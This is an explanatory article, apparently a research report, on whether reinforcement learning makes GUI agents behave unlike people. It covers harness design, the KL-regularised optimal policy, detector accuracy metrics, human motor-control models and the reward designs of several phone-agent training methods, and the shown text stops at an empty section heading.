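# Does reinforcement learning make phone and web agents behave unlike people?

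## How phone and web agents are trained, and what counts as human-like

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates an app, website or desktop through its graphical user interface, meaning the same buttons, menus and text boxes that a person uses. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and a picture of the screen, then taps, types and scrolls until the task is finished. Google's *Computer use* documentation for Gemini developers lists form filling, website testing and price research among the uses of this feature. Many developers train such agents with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. The score usually depends on whether the agent finished the task, and little or not at all on how it did so.

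If nothing in the score keeps an agent close to the way people use a phone, RL may make it behave less like a person and make the agent easier for apps and websites to detect. But the differences may also come from elsewhere, mainly from the harness, the software that shows the model the screen and turns its chosen actions into taps, keystrokes and scrolls. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what each part of the system does.

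### One task through the loop

Suppose a phone's owner asks an agent to move the 7:00 alarm to 6:30. Philipp Schmid's guide *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026) gives complete working code for a system that would handle the request. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model returns a short function call, perhaps `open_app` with the name of the clock app. The harness opens the app and sends back a new screenshot, which shows the list of alarms. The model then returns something like `click(y=300, x=500)`. The harness taps there, the editing screen opens, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a text reply with no further action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent documentation for the Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop".

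The model's output specifies little about the physical gesture. `click(y=300, x=500)` is a point on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, Schmid's harness converts it to a point 540 pixels across and 576 down, and runs Android's tap command there. The model never specifies how long the tap lasts, because the function has no field for it. For a drag, the model supplies the start and end points, the harness always sets the duration to 300 milliseconds, and Android's swipe command supplies the path. If the owner also wants the alarm labelled "early train", the harness passes the whole phrase to Android's text command. Schmid instructs the model never to use the on-screen keyboard.

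Other systems divide the work at the same place. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's MAI-UI team trained for phones, browsers and desktops. In the model's list of actions, a click is one pair of coordinates and a drag is two. Google's sample code for browsers also adds steps that the model didn't choose. When the model outputs a typing action, the code first selects and deletes whatever is in the field, and it pauses for one second after every action. A website that logged the visit could record both the deletion and the regular pauses.

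The harness controls almost all of the timing within a tap or swipe, but both the model and the harness affect the timing between actions. In Schmid's version, the model can set how long a long press lasts (two seconds by default) and can request a wait of a given length. The time the model takes to compute each answer also adds a gap between taps, whatever the harness does. Some models return several actions at once, which the harness then runs in order without calling the model in between. Around 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on two desktop benchmarks came in such batches.

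### Demonstrations, then a reward

Researchers call the model in this loop a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on the current screen and, usually, what has happened so far. The sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. Developers typically train the policy in two stages.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. If a recording shows the list of alarms and then a tap on the 7:00 row, training raises the probability of that tap on that screen. For Qwen-UI-Agent, the demonstrators were largely other AI agents. Strong general-purpose models wrote the practice tasks, agents attempted them, and the pipeline kept the attempts that passed a check. A judging model then selected the useful parts: runs of steps that advanced the task, the first step of each reconsideration, and recoveries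 from mistakes. Comparing this model before and after RL would therefore measure what RL changed, but the starting point would be a model already trained largely on selected AI behaviour rather than a person.

RL uses the model's own attempts instead. The agent tries the alarm task several times, on copies of the phone that the developers can reset, and a program inspects the final state. If the clock's stored data contain an alarm at 6:30 and none at 7:00, the attempt scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts likelier. The MAI-UI team built about 10,000 pairs of tasks and checking programs for this purpose. Its checkers for web tasks look at the page and the stored data, so that different sequences of actions earn the same credit if they reach the required state. Under a pure success reward, three taps and thirty taps are worth the same,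 provided that the agent stays within its step limit. (The team also ran an earlier RL stage that scored single actions, with marks for choosing the right kind of action and penalties for repetition, so success was not the only thing it rewarded.)

One reason to add RL is that agents trained only to copy demonstrations are fragile, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*. Demonstrations cover only the screens that the demonstrator reached. An agent that makes a mistake lands on a screen it has no example for, where it is more likely to make another, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length. Apps also get redesigned after the demonstrations are recorded. The MAI-UI team adds that training on successful demonstrations doesn't explicitly suppress a model's habitual errors, such as saying it has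 changed the alarm before it presses Save.

The survey's remaining argument is the most relevant to human-likeness. A model that only copies demonstrations will copy their detours too, whereas RL can discover paths "more efficient than available demonstrations". The claim applies when the reward is reliable and the agent can explore safely. Only a comparison with people can show whether trained agents actually take shorter routes than people do.

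By late 2026 the best agents complete most of the tasks in the standard phone benchmarks. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 82.1% of the 117 app-only tasks in MobileWorld, 73 of which span more than one app. In October *Trace2World* (2026) still listed it ahead of UI-Venus-2 (76.1%) and Kimi-K3 (74.4%). AndroidWorld has 116 tasks and a human baseline of 80%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on it for Minitap, a system that divides each task among five model-driven agents. A task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The average run solved 98.0% of tasks, and 94.0% of tasks were solved in all three runs. Desktop work is slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

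These scores measure a model and its harness together. When Favreau and colleagues merged the five agents in an earlier version of Minitap into one and left its other mechanisms on, success fell by 26 points on a 90-task subset. *Coati* (2026) reports new AndroidWorld runs in which Artemis and FinalRun scored 77.6% and 59.9% under common conditions, compared with 99.1% and 97.4% on the public leaderboard. The new runs used different underlying models and harnesses from the leaderboard runs.

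### Three levels of behaviour

Behaviour on a screen can resemble a person's in one respect and not in another, so it helps to separate three levels.

The input level is how an action is physically carried out. In the alarm task, this includes how many milliseconds the tap on the 7:00 row lasts. The action level is which action the model picks and where on the screen it aims, such as the exact centre of the row or somewhere near the digits. The workflow level covers the methods, detours, corrections and goals across the whole task. For example, one person edits the existing alarm, while another deletes it and makes a new one, or opens the timer tab by mistake and comes back.

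RL changes the model, and the model's output doesn't include tap duration. If the harness sets that duration, RL can't change it, so an odd tap length isn't evidence about RL. Any effect of RL has to appear in what the model outputs, mostly at the action and workflow levels.

But the harness also affects those levels. Minitap's includes a loop detector, written in ordinary code, that checks for patterns such as the same action on the same screen three times in the last twelve steps. When it finds one, it adds a warning to the model's input. If it triggers again before a new screen appears, it forces the agent to make a new plan. If that system's trajectories show little aimless repetition, this may be partly due to the detector rather than training.

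Human-likeness is closeness to a particular sample of people, on a particular measure and at a particular level, and the word means very little unless all three are stated.

### Unlike people, detectable, inefficient, wrong

Discussions of agent behaviour often run these four descriptions together, but each can hold without the others.

An agent can behave unlike a person and still be correct and efficient. In one desktop task, Qwen-UI-Agent had to find a particular city photo and some usable weather filters among many image files. Instead of opening the files one by one, it wrote a single command that combined all the candidates into one large picture and inspected that, an approach few office workers would think of.

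An agent can complete a task correctly but inefficiently. AndroidWorld gives each task a step budget of ten times its rated complexity, but Minitap's set-up did not enforce this limit. The earlier version of Minitap used more device actions than the budget in 35 of its 193 successful runs. These runs were long by the system's own standard, since its median successful run took nine actions. The counts don't show whether a person would have taken similar detours.

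People also fail at these tasks. The human baseline on AndroidWorld is 80%, so people failed a fifth of the time. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites, people scored 78.2% and Qwen-UI-Agent scored 73.6%. An agent that never fails is therefore less like the human sample in this respect than one that sometimes does. Equal failure rates would not show that an agent behaves like people, however, because people may fail for different reasons. Among 105 failed runs of a single-agent baseline, Favreau and colleagues attributed 31 to misreading the screen or aiming at the wrong element and 20 to repeating an action that kept failing.

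Whether a platform can detect an agent's behaviour depends on what the platform records and how much of it. If 300 milliseconds is an ordinary length for a human swipe, one swipe of that length would not look odd, but fifty in a row of exactly that length would. Behaviour can also be plainly unlike a person's but leave no trace in the platform's records. Qwen-UI-Agent's stitched picture came from a command on the local machine, which a website open in another window would not have recorded.

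### Scoring a detector

A detector is a rule or a trained classifier that decides from recorded behaviour whether a visitor is a person or an agent. Researchers test it on visits whose origin they know. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of visits it labels correctly. If half the visits come from agents, tossing a coin gives 50% accuracy on average, and so does answering "person" every time, so 50% counts as chance. Chance is lower when there are more possible answers. For example, a classifier that has to name which of ten equally common models produced a visit would get 10% on average by guessing.

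Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. On a site where one visit in a hundred comes from an agent, a detector that always answers "person" is 99% accurate and catches nothing. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged visits that really came from agents, and recall is the share of agent visits that the detector flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

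Suppose a detector flags 90% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of people. On a test set of 500 agents and 500 people, its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. On a site where agents make one in every hundred visits, it would flag 90 of the 100 agents in 10,000 visits, but also 990 of the 9,900 people. Accuracy would still be 90%, but precision would drop to about 8% and F1 to about 15%. A high score on a balanced test set shows that agents and people differ in the recorded data, but not that a platform could safely block visitors on that basis.

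A detector that can't tell agents from people can also have an F1 above 50%. On a test with equal numbers of agent and human examples, a detector that answers "agent" every time has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. An F1 of 70% on such a test is only about 3 points better.

All of these numbers depend on which people the agents are compared with. An efficient agent may look ordinary next to someone who resets the same alarm every night in a few taps, but suspiciously direct next to someone searching through the menus of a new phone. Paid testers following written instructions may behave differently from owners doing their own tasks, and people who control a phone by voice or with a switch produce input unlike that of either group. If the people in a study used real phones and the agents used emulators, which are phones simulated in software, a classifier can score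 well by detecting the difference between devices, even if the behaviour was the same.

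## What reward maximisation predicts about an agent's behaviour

Most practical RL methods for language models maximise reward minus a penalty that grows as the trained model departs from its reference policy, the model before RL. This objective has an exact solution, so we can work out which behaviour training favours before looking at any real agent.

For a single decision, training tries to maximise

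J(π) = Σₐ π(a|s) · r(s,a) − β · Σₐ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

Here s is the situation, meaning the current screen, instruction and history, and a is an action, such as tapping a given button. The policy in training picks a with probability π(a|s), and the reference policy picks it with probability π_ref(a|s). The average reward that follows the action is r(s,a). Σₐ sums over all available actions, so the first term is the average reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalised.

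The policy with the highest J is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( r(s,a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. It differentiates J with respect to each probability, under the constraint that they sum to one, and sets the result to zero. This shows that log π* equals log π_ref plus r/β plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

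When a task takes many actions, as most do, Q*(s,a) replaces r(s,a). Q*(s,a) is the reward the agent can still expect after action a if it acts optimally from then on, minus the penalties it will incur on the way. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the best policy has the same exponential form at every step, and *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies that form to language-model agents.

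### An invented example

Suppose people reach a certain phone setting by search 30% of the time and through the menus 70% of the time. Search succeeds on 90% of attempts and the menus on 60%, so if success scores 1 and failure 0, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose also that supervised fine-tuning on human recordings produces a reference policy with exactly the same 30/70 split.

With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of search by exp(9) and the weight of menus by exp(6). This multiplies the odds of search by exp(3), or about 20. The odds rise from 30 to 70, or 0.43, to about 8.6, so the agent searches about 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8, and search rises only to about 44%.

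A larger penalty can make always searching worse than the human mix. The human mix has a reward of 0.69 and no penalty, so its J is 0.69. At β = 0.1, always searching has a reward of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.12, so its J is 0.78, slightly below the optimum of 0.79. At β = 0.5, its penalty rises to 0.60 and its J falls to 0.30, so the agent would do better to keep the human mix.

Both values of β are large by current standards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two actions start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to choose that action as the other.

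The example also treats the two success rates as fixed, but real agents fail partly through their own later mistakes, which RL can reduce. If every failure in the example came from the agent's own later choices, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would use search only 39% of the time, because the agent would have learned to finish the task by either method. RL shifts the choice of method a lot only when one method remains better after the agent has practised both.

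### From a shifted choice to detection

Suppose a detector sees one such choice, and people and agents are equally common. Its best strategy is to name whichever source makes that choice likelier. At β = 0.1, it answers "agent" when it sees a search and "person" when it sees menus. It is then right about 90% of the agents and 70% of the people, or 80% overall. In general,

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ · Σₐ | p_person(a) − p_agent(a) |

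TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 when people and agents behave identically to 1 when their behaviour never overlaps. The formula follows from the strategy because each observation adds the larger of its two probabilities to the detector's accuracy, and the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. With only two options, TV is the gap between the search shares. That gap is 0.60 at β = 0.1 and 0.14 at β = 0.5, which gives accuracies of about 80% and 57%. No detector can be more accurate with the same single observation.

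More choices can improve performance. Each one is weak evidence, but if the choices are independent, the evidence accumulates and chance variation matters less.

| Penalty | Agent's search share | Best accuracy from one choice | Best accuracy from ten independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| β = 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 99% |
| None | 100% | 85% | Nearly 100% |

At β = 0.5, a hundred choices would raise the accuracy to about 93%. Combining several different weakly informative features can raise it in the same way.

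Independence is a strong assumption about people, though, because they have habits. An agent can match the human average on every action and still not resemble any individual. Suppose the 30% are a fixed group who always search, and everyone else always uses the menus. An agent that chose at random in those proportions each time would match people on any single choice. Over ten choices, however, it would have a 97% chance of using both methods, which none of these people would do.

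### Which features should move

Training shifts the features of an agent's behaviour that affect its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the log-odds between two actions shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β. When β is small, the agent therefore almost always chooses the action whose reward is slightly but reliably higher.

The number of steps can be one of these features even when the score depends only on success. In the standard formulation that Hu and colleagues use, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a success after three actions is worth 0.97 and a success after thirty is worth 0.74. That gap is almost as large as the one between search and menus. The gap disappears when γ = 1, unless the developers add a bonus for short paths.

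RL can also make an agent behave more like people. Suppose the reference policy learned from other AI agents, as Qwen-UI-Agent's largely did, and chooses search 10% of the time, while people choose it 30% of the time. At β = 0.5, RL raises the agent's rate to 17%, which is closer to the human rate. At β = 0.1, it overshoots to 69%. The theory predicts that RL moves an agent towards higher reward, but whether this also moves it away from human behaviour depends on how the agent and people behaved to begin with.

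Features that don't affect reward should stay as they were in the reference policy. In the alarm task, tapping the digits of the 7:00 row and tapping its label both open the editing screen. If the reference policy taps the digits four times as often as the label, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two equally good answers. One started out 15 times as likely as the other, and the ratio was still 15 after training. So a success reward won't correct a harmless habit that people don't share. This kind of penalised training also won't add something that the reference policy never does, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

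In practice these neutral features may drift. Without a penalty, every split between taps on the digits and taps on the label earns the same reward, so nothing keeps the original split in place. Each update also uses a limited number of attempts, and if several successful ones happen to include taps on the digits, the update can make such taps more frequent in the next batch. The theory doesn't predict whether this drift will move the agent towards or away from what people do.

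Training the model can't change features that the harness sets, such as the fixed drag duration in Schmid's phone system. RL can change how often the agent drags, and therefore how many of these durations a website or app records. So if the harness stays the same, a detector that uses only the duration of individual drags should be equally accurate before and after RL. If its accuracy changes, something other than the drag setting must have changed.

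### Entropy loss in practice

Researchers usually measure how concentrated a policy is by its entropy, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) · log π(a|s). Entropy is zero for a policy that always makes the same choice and 0.69 for an even split between two options. The human mix of search and menus has an entropy of 0.61. The trained agent's entropy falls to 0.33 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 it rises to almost 0.69 because RL has moved probability towards the rarer option, so reward maximisation doesn't always reduce variety.

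Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the general version of this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Reinforcing an action that was already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, by default with no KL penalty. Entropy fell to near zero across the experiments, because the models' confident choices tended to earn reward. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They add that other researchers have seen different patterns when using different models or training data that the model hadn't generated itself.

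*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, reports that the entropy of a search agent also fell, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. It attributes the fall to a feedback loop in which RL reinforces the winning choices, so the agent tries fewer alternatives, which leaves fewer to reinforce. It also records an explosion of entropy among later versions, so training could go wrong in either direction.

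The training algorithm also affects how much entropy, or variety, remains in an agent's behaviour. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the group. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains theoretically why entropy collapses under GRPO while two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, partly preserve it. The paper also introduces methods that control entropy directly. They kept more variety than their baselines and scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps by writing code. An agent can therefore perform well without being repetitive.

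Some of the pressure towards narrow behaviour comes from the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward drives a policy towards a small set of outcomes even when others are about as good, and that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". GX-Chen and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by analysing the exact optimum, which is concentrated on few outcomes under common settings. More computing power or better optimisation would only bring the agent closer to that optimum.

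Both papers propose remedies that would make an agent's behaviour more varied, but not necessarily human-like. The first remedy makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so the agent in the example would search 60% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues' method gives all sufficiently good solutions equal probability, which would lower that to 50%. Both agents would be more varied than one that always searches, but neither would match people, who search 30% of the time.

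Entropy figures for language models also may not show how much an agent's actions on a screen vary. Cui and colleagues average entropy over tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and many of a GUI agent's tokens may belong to the reasoning it writes before it acts. An agent could use fixed phrasing while varying its taps, or the reverse, so the variation in its taps can only be measured from recorded actions.

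### Optimisation under human limits

The strongest objection to all this is that people optimise too. A long line of research explains human movement as the solution to an optimisation problem, and often predicts it closely.

People reach for a button in much the same way, although the hand could take infinitely many paths and move at any number of speeds. Their reaches are smooth, and in quick movements the speed rises and falls in a symmetrical bell shape. The 1998 minimum-variance theory of movement derives this from the single assumption that the brain's commands to the muscles are noisy, with stronger commands being noisier. Abrupt movements need strong commands, so they scatter more widely around the target. If the nervous system chooses the movement that lands most consistently in a given time, the movement will be smooth and its speed will follow a bell shape, even without a separate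 preference for smoothness.

The same assumption accounts for Fitts's law, which predicts how long it takes to point at something:

T = a + b · log₂( 2A / W )

T is the movement time, A is the distance to the target and W is its width. Researchers estimate the constants a and b from measurements. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds b to the time. Under the minimum-variance theory, hitting a small target requires a narrow scatter, which requires weaker commands, so the hand takes longer to cover the distance. A person who slows down for a tiny "close" button is therefore behaving optimally, given the noise in their hand movements.

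RL can find such solutions by trial and error. Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Touchscreen Typing As Optimal Supervisory Control*, built a simulated typist from four connected RL agents. One moves the finger, which becomes less accurate with speed and distance. Another moves the eyes, which see only a small area sharply. A third looks for typing errors, and a supervisor decides whether the eyes should guide the finger or check the text. The supervisor receives a reward at the end of each sentence, minus penalties for the time taken and any errors left in. The team used no human typing data in training. They took the limits of hand and eye from earlier research, then compared the simulated typist with 30 people who had each typed 20 sentences on the same model of phone.

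| One-finger typing, average | People | Simulated typist |
|---|---|---|
| Time between key presses | 381 ms | 399 ms |
| Words per minute | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Backspaces per sentence | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Glances at the text per sentence | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Share of time looking at the keyboard | 70% | 87% |
| Finger travel per sentence | 25.3 cm | 22.1 cm |

The model fell within one standard deviation of the human average on eight of the ten measures that Jokinen and colleagues used. The exceptions were finger travel, which was 2.4 standard deviations below the human average, and time spent looking at the keyboard. When the researchers added automatic correction of most near-miss key presses, the model typed faster and checked its text less often, as people might, although nobody had programmed it to.

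The model did not accurately predict how typing changes when people switch from one finger to two thumbs. People's time between key presses fell from 384 to 272 milliseconds, and they made more errors. The model's time fell only from 399 to 376 milliseconds, and it made fewer errors. Jokinen and colleagues suspect that the model's optimum differed from human behaviour because they had left out a physical constraint. The corners of the phone confine the thumbs, which lets people move them quickly without losing their place.

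Later models in this line add further limits. *CRTypist*, by Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), includes a working memory that fades, so the simulated typist grows less sure of what it has typed and has to look again. It works directly from the pixels on the screen, and it matched or improved on the earlier model's account of typing speed, error correction and proofreading. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) adds the choice of whether to accept a suggested word, and trains its agents at a range of finger speeds measured in people.

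These simulated typists and a phone agent can have similar goals, since all of them earn reward for completing something correctly, but they act under different constraints. RL can push an agent away from human behaviour only if the reward or the available actions leave out constraints that shape that behaviour, such as physical effort and imprecise movement. The interface in Schmid's guide leaves these out. A tap lands exactly where the model aimed, and a small, distant button takes no more effort than a large one nearby, so nothing in training would produce Fitts's law. Text arrives as a complete phrase, so there are no typing slips to notice and correct.

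Developers can also restrict which actions an agent can choose. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) made agents in simulated hand-control tasks choose among short action segments learned from human demonstrations, and the agents' movements became more like people's. A typical GUI agent has no such restriction, but it faces other difficulties, such as step limits and misread screens, and RL should adapt it to those.

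The argument is weaker at the workflow level, because people also have reason to avoid extra screens, which take up their time, and those who use an app every day learn its shortcuts. A reward that favours short routes could therefore make an agent more like an experienced user and less like a beginner.

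## How training methods reward success, short paths and accurate taps

RL changes the features of a GUI agent's behaviour that affect reward, so its effect depends on what developers reward and how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Hu and colleagues find that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its variants are the dominant algorithms for training agents that learn by operating working apps.

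### One group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a language model on mathematics problems, and it works the same way on the alarm task. The current model attempts the task several times and a checker scores each attempt. Suppose there are four attempts. Two leave the alarm at 6:30, one never presses Save, and one sets 6:30 in the evening, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage:

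A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These figures depend on how the developer computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would give ±0.87. The update then raises the probability of the model's outputs in the two successes and lowers the probability of its outputs in the two failures, in proportion to the advantages. A clipping rule limits how much the model can gain from changing any one probability in a single update, and the usual KL penalty applies.

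GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every step in it. If a successful attempt opened the timer tab by mistake and then went back, the mistaken tap gets the same +1 as the tap on Save. Training removes a harmless detour only if attempts that contain it score lower on average, which they may not when the reward depends only on success.

A reward for short paths changes this. If the direct attempt took eight steps and the one with the detour took ten, a developer might score them 1 and 0.8. The advantages become about +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. Training still encourages both successes, but it reinforces the direct one about 57% more strongly.

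A pure success reward puts less pressure on behaviour as the agent improves. If all four attempts at a task succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the agent back towards the reference policy. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, found that the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% while they trained a phone agent, as its choices became more predictable.

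A path-length reward continues to shape the agent even when every attempt succeeds. Suppose all four attempts succeed, one in eight steps and three in ten. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1.73 for the shortest attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages three attempts that did what the owner asked. The advantages would be practically the same if the slower attempts had each taken nine steps or thirty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

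The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this division as a bias towards tasks whose attempts vary little in score. It reports a proposal to drop the division, which would shrink the advantages in the last example to +0.15 and −0.05. But the agent would also learn less from hard tasks with few successes. Under standard GRPO, a single success among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas each success gets +1 when half the attempts succeed. Training therefore strongly reinforces the route that worked that one time, whether or not a person would have taken it.

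### MobileRL's shortest-path reward

In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) included a path-length reward in a complete training pipeline and tested the pipeline with and without that reward. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and GLM-4.1V (9 billion), in three stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 97,900 recorded steps without written reasoning. About 62,200 of these came from the team's own collection of human demonstrations and successful attempts by models, and the rest came from AndroidControl, a public dataset of phone demonstrations. The second stage used 23,600 steps with written reasoning. A model proposed reasoning and an action for each step, and the team kept the proposals whose action matched the demonstrator's. So this agent, unlike Qwen-UI-Agent, had learned largely from human demonstrations before RL began.

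The third stage was RL, with 16 attempts per task. The tasks were 2,000 variations on AndroidWorld's templates. The 7-billion-parameter model also trained on 1,103 tasks in the apps of a second benchmark, AndroidLab. The RL algorithm, AdaGRPO, makes three changes to standard GRPO.

The method stores the attempts with the highest advantages in a buffer and mixes them with new attempts in later updates. A lone success among failures has the highest advantage, so the buffer tends to keep rare successes on difficult tasks. Replaying them should strengthen the specific routes they took, although this is an inference from the method.

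If every attempt at a task fails for two consecutive epochs (passes through the training set), the system samples that task less often for three epochs and then removes it permanently.

The last change is the shortest-path reward adjustment. A failed attempt still earns 0. A successful attempt of T steps earns

R = 1 − α · (T − T_min) / T

where T_min is the length of the shortest success at the same task and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Xu and colleagues set α to 1, which reduces the formula to T_min / T. Ten steps against a best of eight therefore earns 0.8, as in the alarm example. Two extra steps cost 20% there, but less than 5% on a task whose shortest success took forty.

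The formula compares each attempt with the agent's own best attempt, not with a human route. If every attempt takes twelve steps, they all earn 1, whether a person would have needed eight steps or sixteen. The adjustment can therefore only select among routes the agent already tries. But when the agent happens to find a shortcut, every older route immediately earns less.

On AndroidWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 50.2% after the first stage, 56.8% after the second and 72.0% after RL. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 7.7% to 48.1%, 66.2% and 80.2% over the same stages. Newer agents have since passed these scores, but few reports separate the parts of the reward as carefully. Xu and colleagues repeated the smaller model's RL stage with parts of the stage removed, training only on AndroidWorld tasks and averaging the results over three test runs.

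| Version of the 7-billion agent | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|
| Full AdaGRPO | 71.1% |
| Without the shortest-path reward | 69.1% |
| Without task filtering | 64.8% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without replay or the shortest-path reward | 58.5% |
| Before RL | 56.8% |

The shortest-path reward added only two points to the success rate when replay was also present, but it had a clearer effect on how many steps the agent took. When Xu and colleagues compared the agent with and without this reward task by task, the version with it more often used fewer steps. This held at every level of task difficulty, and separately for tasks that both versions completed and tasks that both failed. This is direct evidence that a reward term shortened an agent's routes. But these counts don't show how many steps the agent saved, and the comparison has no human sample, so it can't show whether the shorter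 routes were more or less like people's.

In one of their worked examples, the task was to create a weekly calendar event. The agent trained only on plain demonstrations set a wrong time and made redundant checks, while the agent trained with RL got every detail right without redundant operations. Careful people ordinarily recheck an entry, but under this reward a check that changes nothing only lengthens the route, so the agent may lose the habit of checking along with the other extra steps.

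### MobileGUI-RL's decaying reward

In *MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the reward for success depends on the absolute number of steps. A successful attempt of T steps earns a base reward multiplied by exp(−λT), where λ sets how fast the reward decays. Fixed upper and lower limits bound the multiplier. If λ were 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the multiplier would be 0.67 for eight steps and 0.61 for ten. Two extra steps reduce the reward by the same proportion on any task, as long as the multiplier stays within its limits.

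A failure earns a negative reward:

R = −β_max · (1 − T / T_max)

T_max is the step limit and β_max is the largest penalty, unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Agents that rarely succeed often learn to give up at once, so the penalty shrinks the longer a failed attempt lasts. If the limit is 25 steps and β_max is 0.5, quitting after five steps gives a reward of −0.4 and failing after twenty gives −0.1. If a group contains those two failures and successes of eight and ten steps, the advantages are about +1.04 and +0.90 for the successes, −0.64 for the long failure and −1.30 for the early exit. The reward favours short successes and long failures. A person who can't find a setting may well give up after five taps, but this agent has an incentive to continue until the limit.

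Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models without first fine-tuning them on demonstrations. They also generated the practice goals without people. An agent explored apps, GPT-4o wrote an instruction to match each sequence of actions, and a simulated test reduced 1,251 candidate tasks to 436 that seemed clear and solvable. Another model judged success from the final screenshots. On AndroidWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 22.0% to 30.0% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 44.8%. On 300 general phone tasks from another benchmark, the smaller model improved from 49.0% to 65.3% and the larger from 42.7% to 58.0%.

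With a plain 1-or-0 reward instead, the two models reached only 23.5% and 35.5% on AndroidWorld. The swap removed the penalty for early failure as well as the decay, so the difference may not come from more efficient routes. A plain reward also gives no signal when every attempt in a group succeeds, so the decay may have helped by keeping the updates going, regardless of its effect on route length. Shi and colleagues report success rates but not step counts, and their results can't separate these explanations.

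Their own example also shows RL making a route longer. The task was to create a 30-minute calendar event with a description. Before RL, the agent skipped the description and never set the end time. After RL, it added the description and set the end time, which took extra steps. So a fair comparison of route lengths before and after training has to use tasks that both versions complete.

Training can favour longer or shorter attempts even when the reward ignores length. Xu and colleagues introduced their adjustment because they believe equal rewards favour long attempts, which contain more steps to reinforce. Whether this happens depends on how the developer averages the update. Shi and colleagues pool all the tokens in a group, so a twenty-step success has roughly twice the influence of a ten-step one. Xu and colleagues' published formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number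 of steps, which should remove this advantage among successes but also weakens the penalty on each step of a long failure. *OR Else* cites work on another variant, Dr. GRPO, which found that the way standard GRPO computes its updates tends to lengthen responses. A path-length reward may partly cancel such a tendency, so an agent trained with one doesn't necessarily take shorter routes than people.

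### Rewards for where to tap

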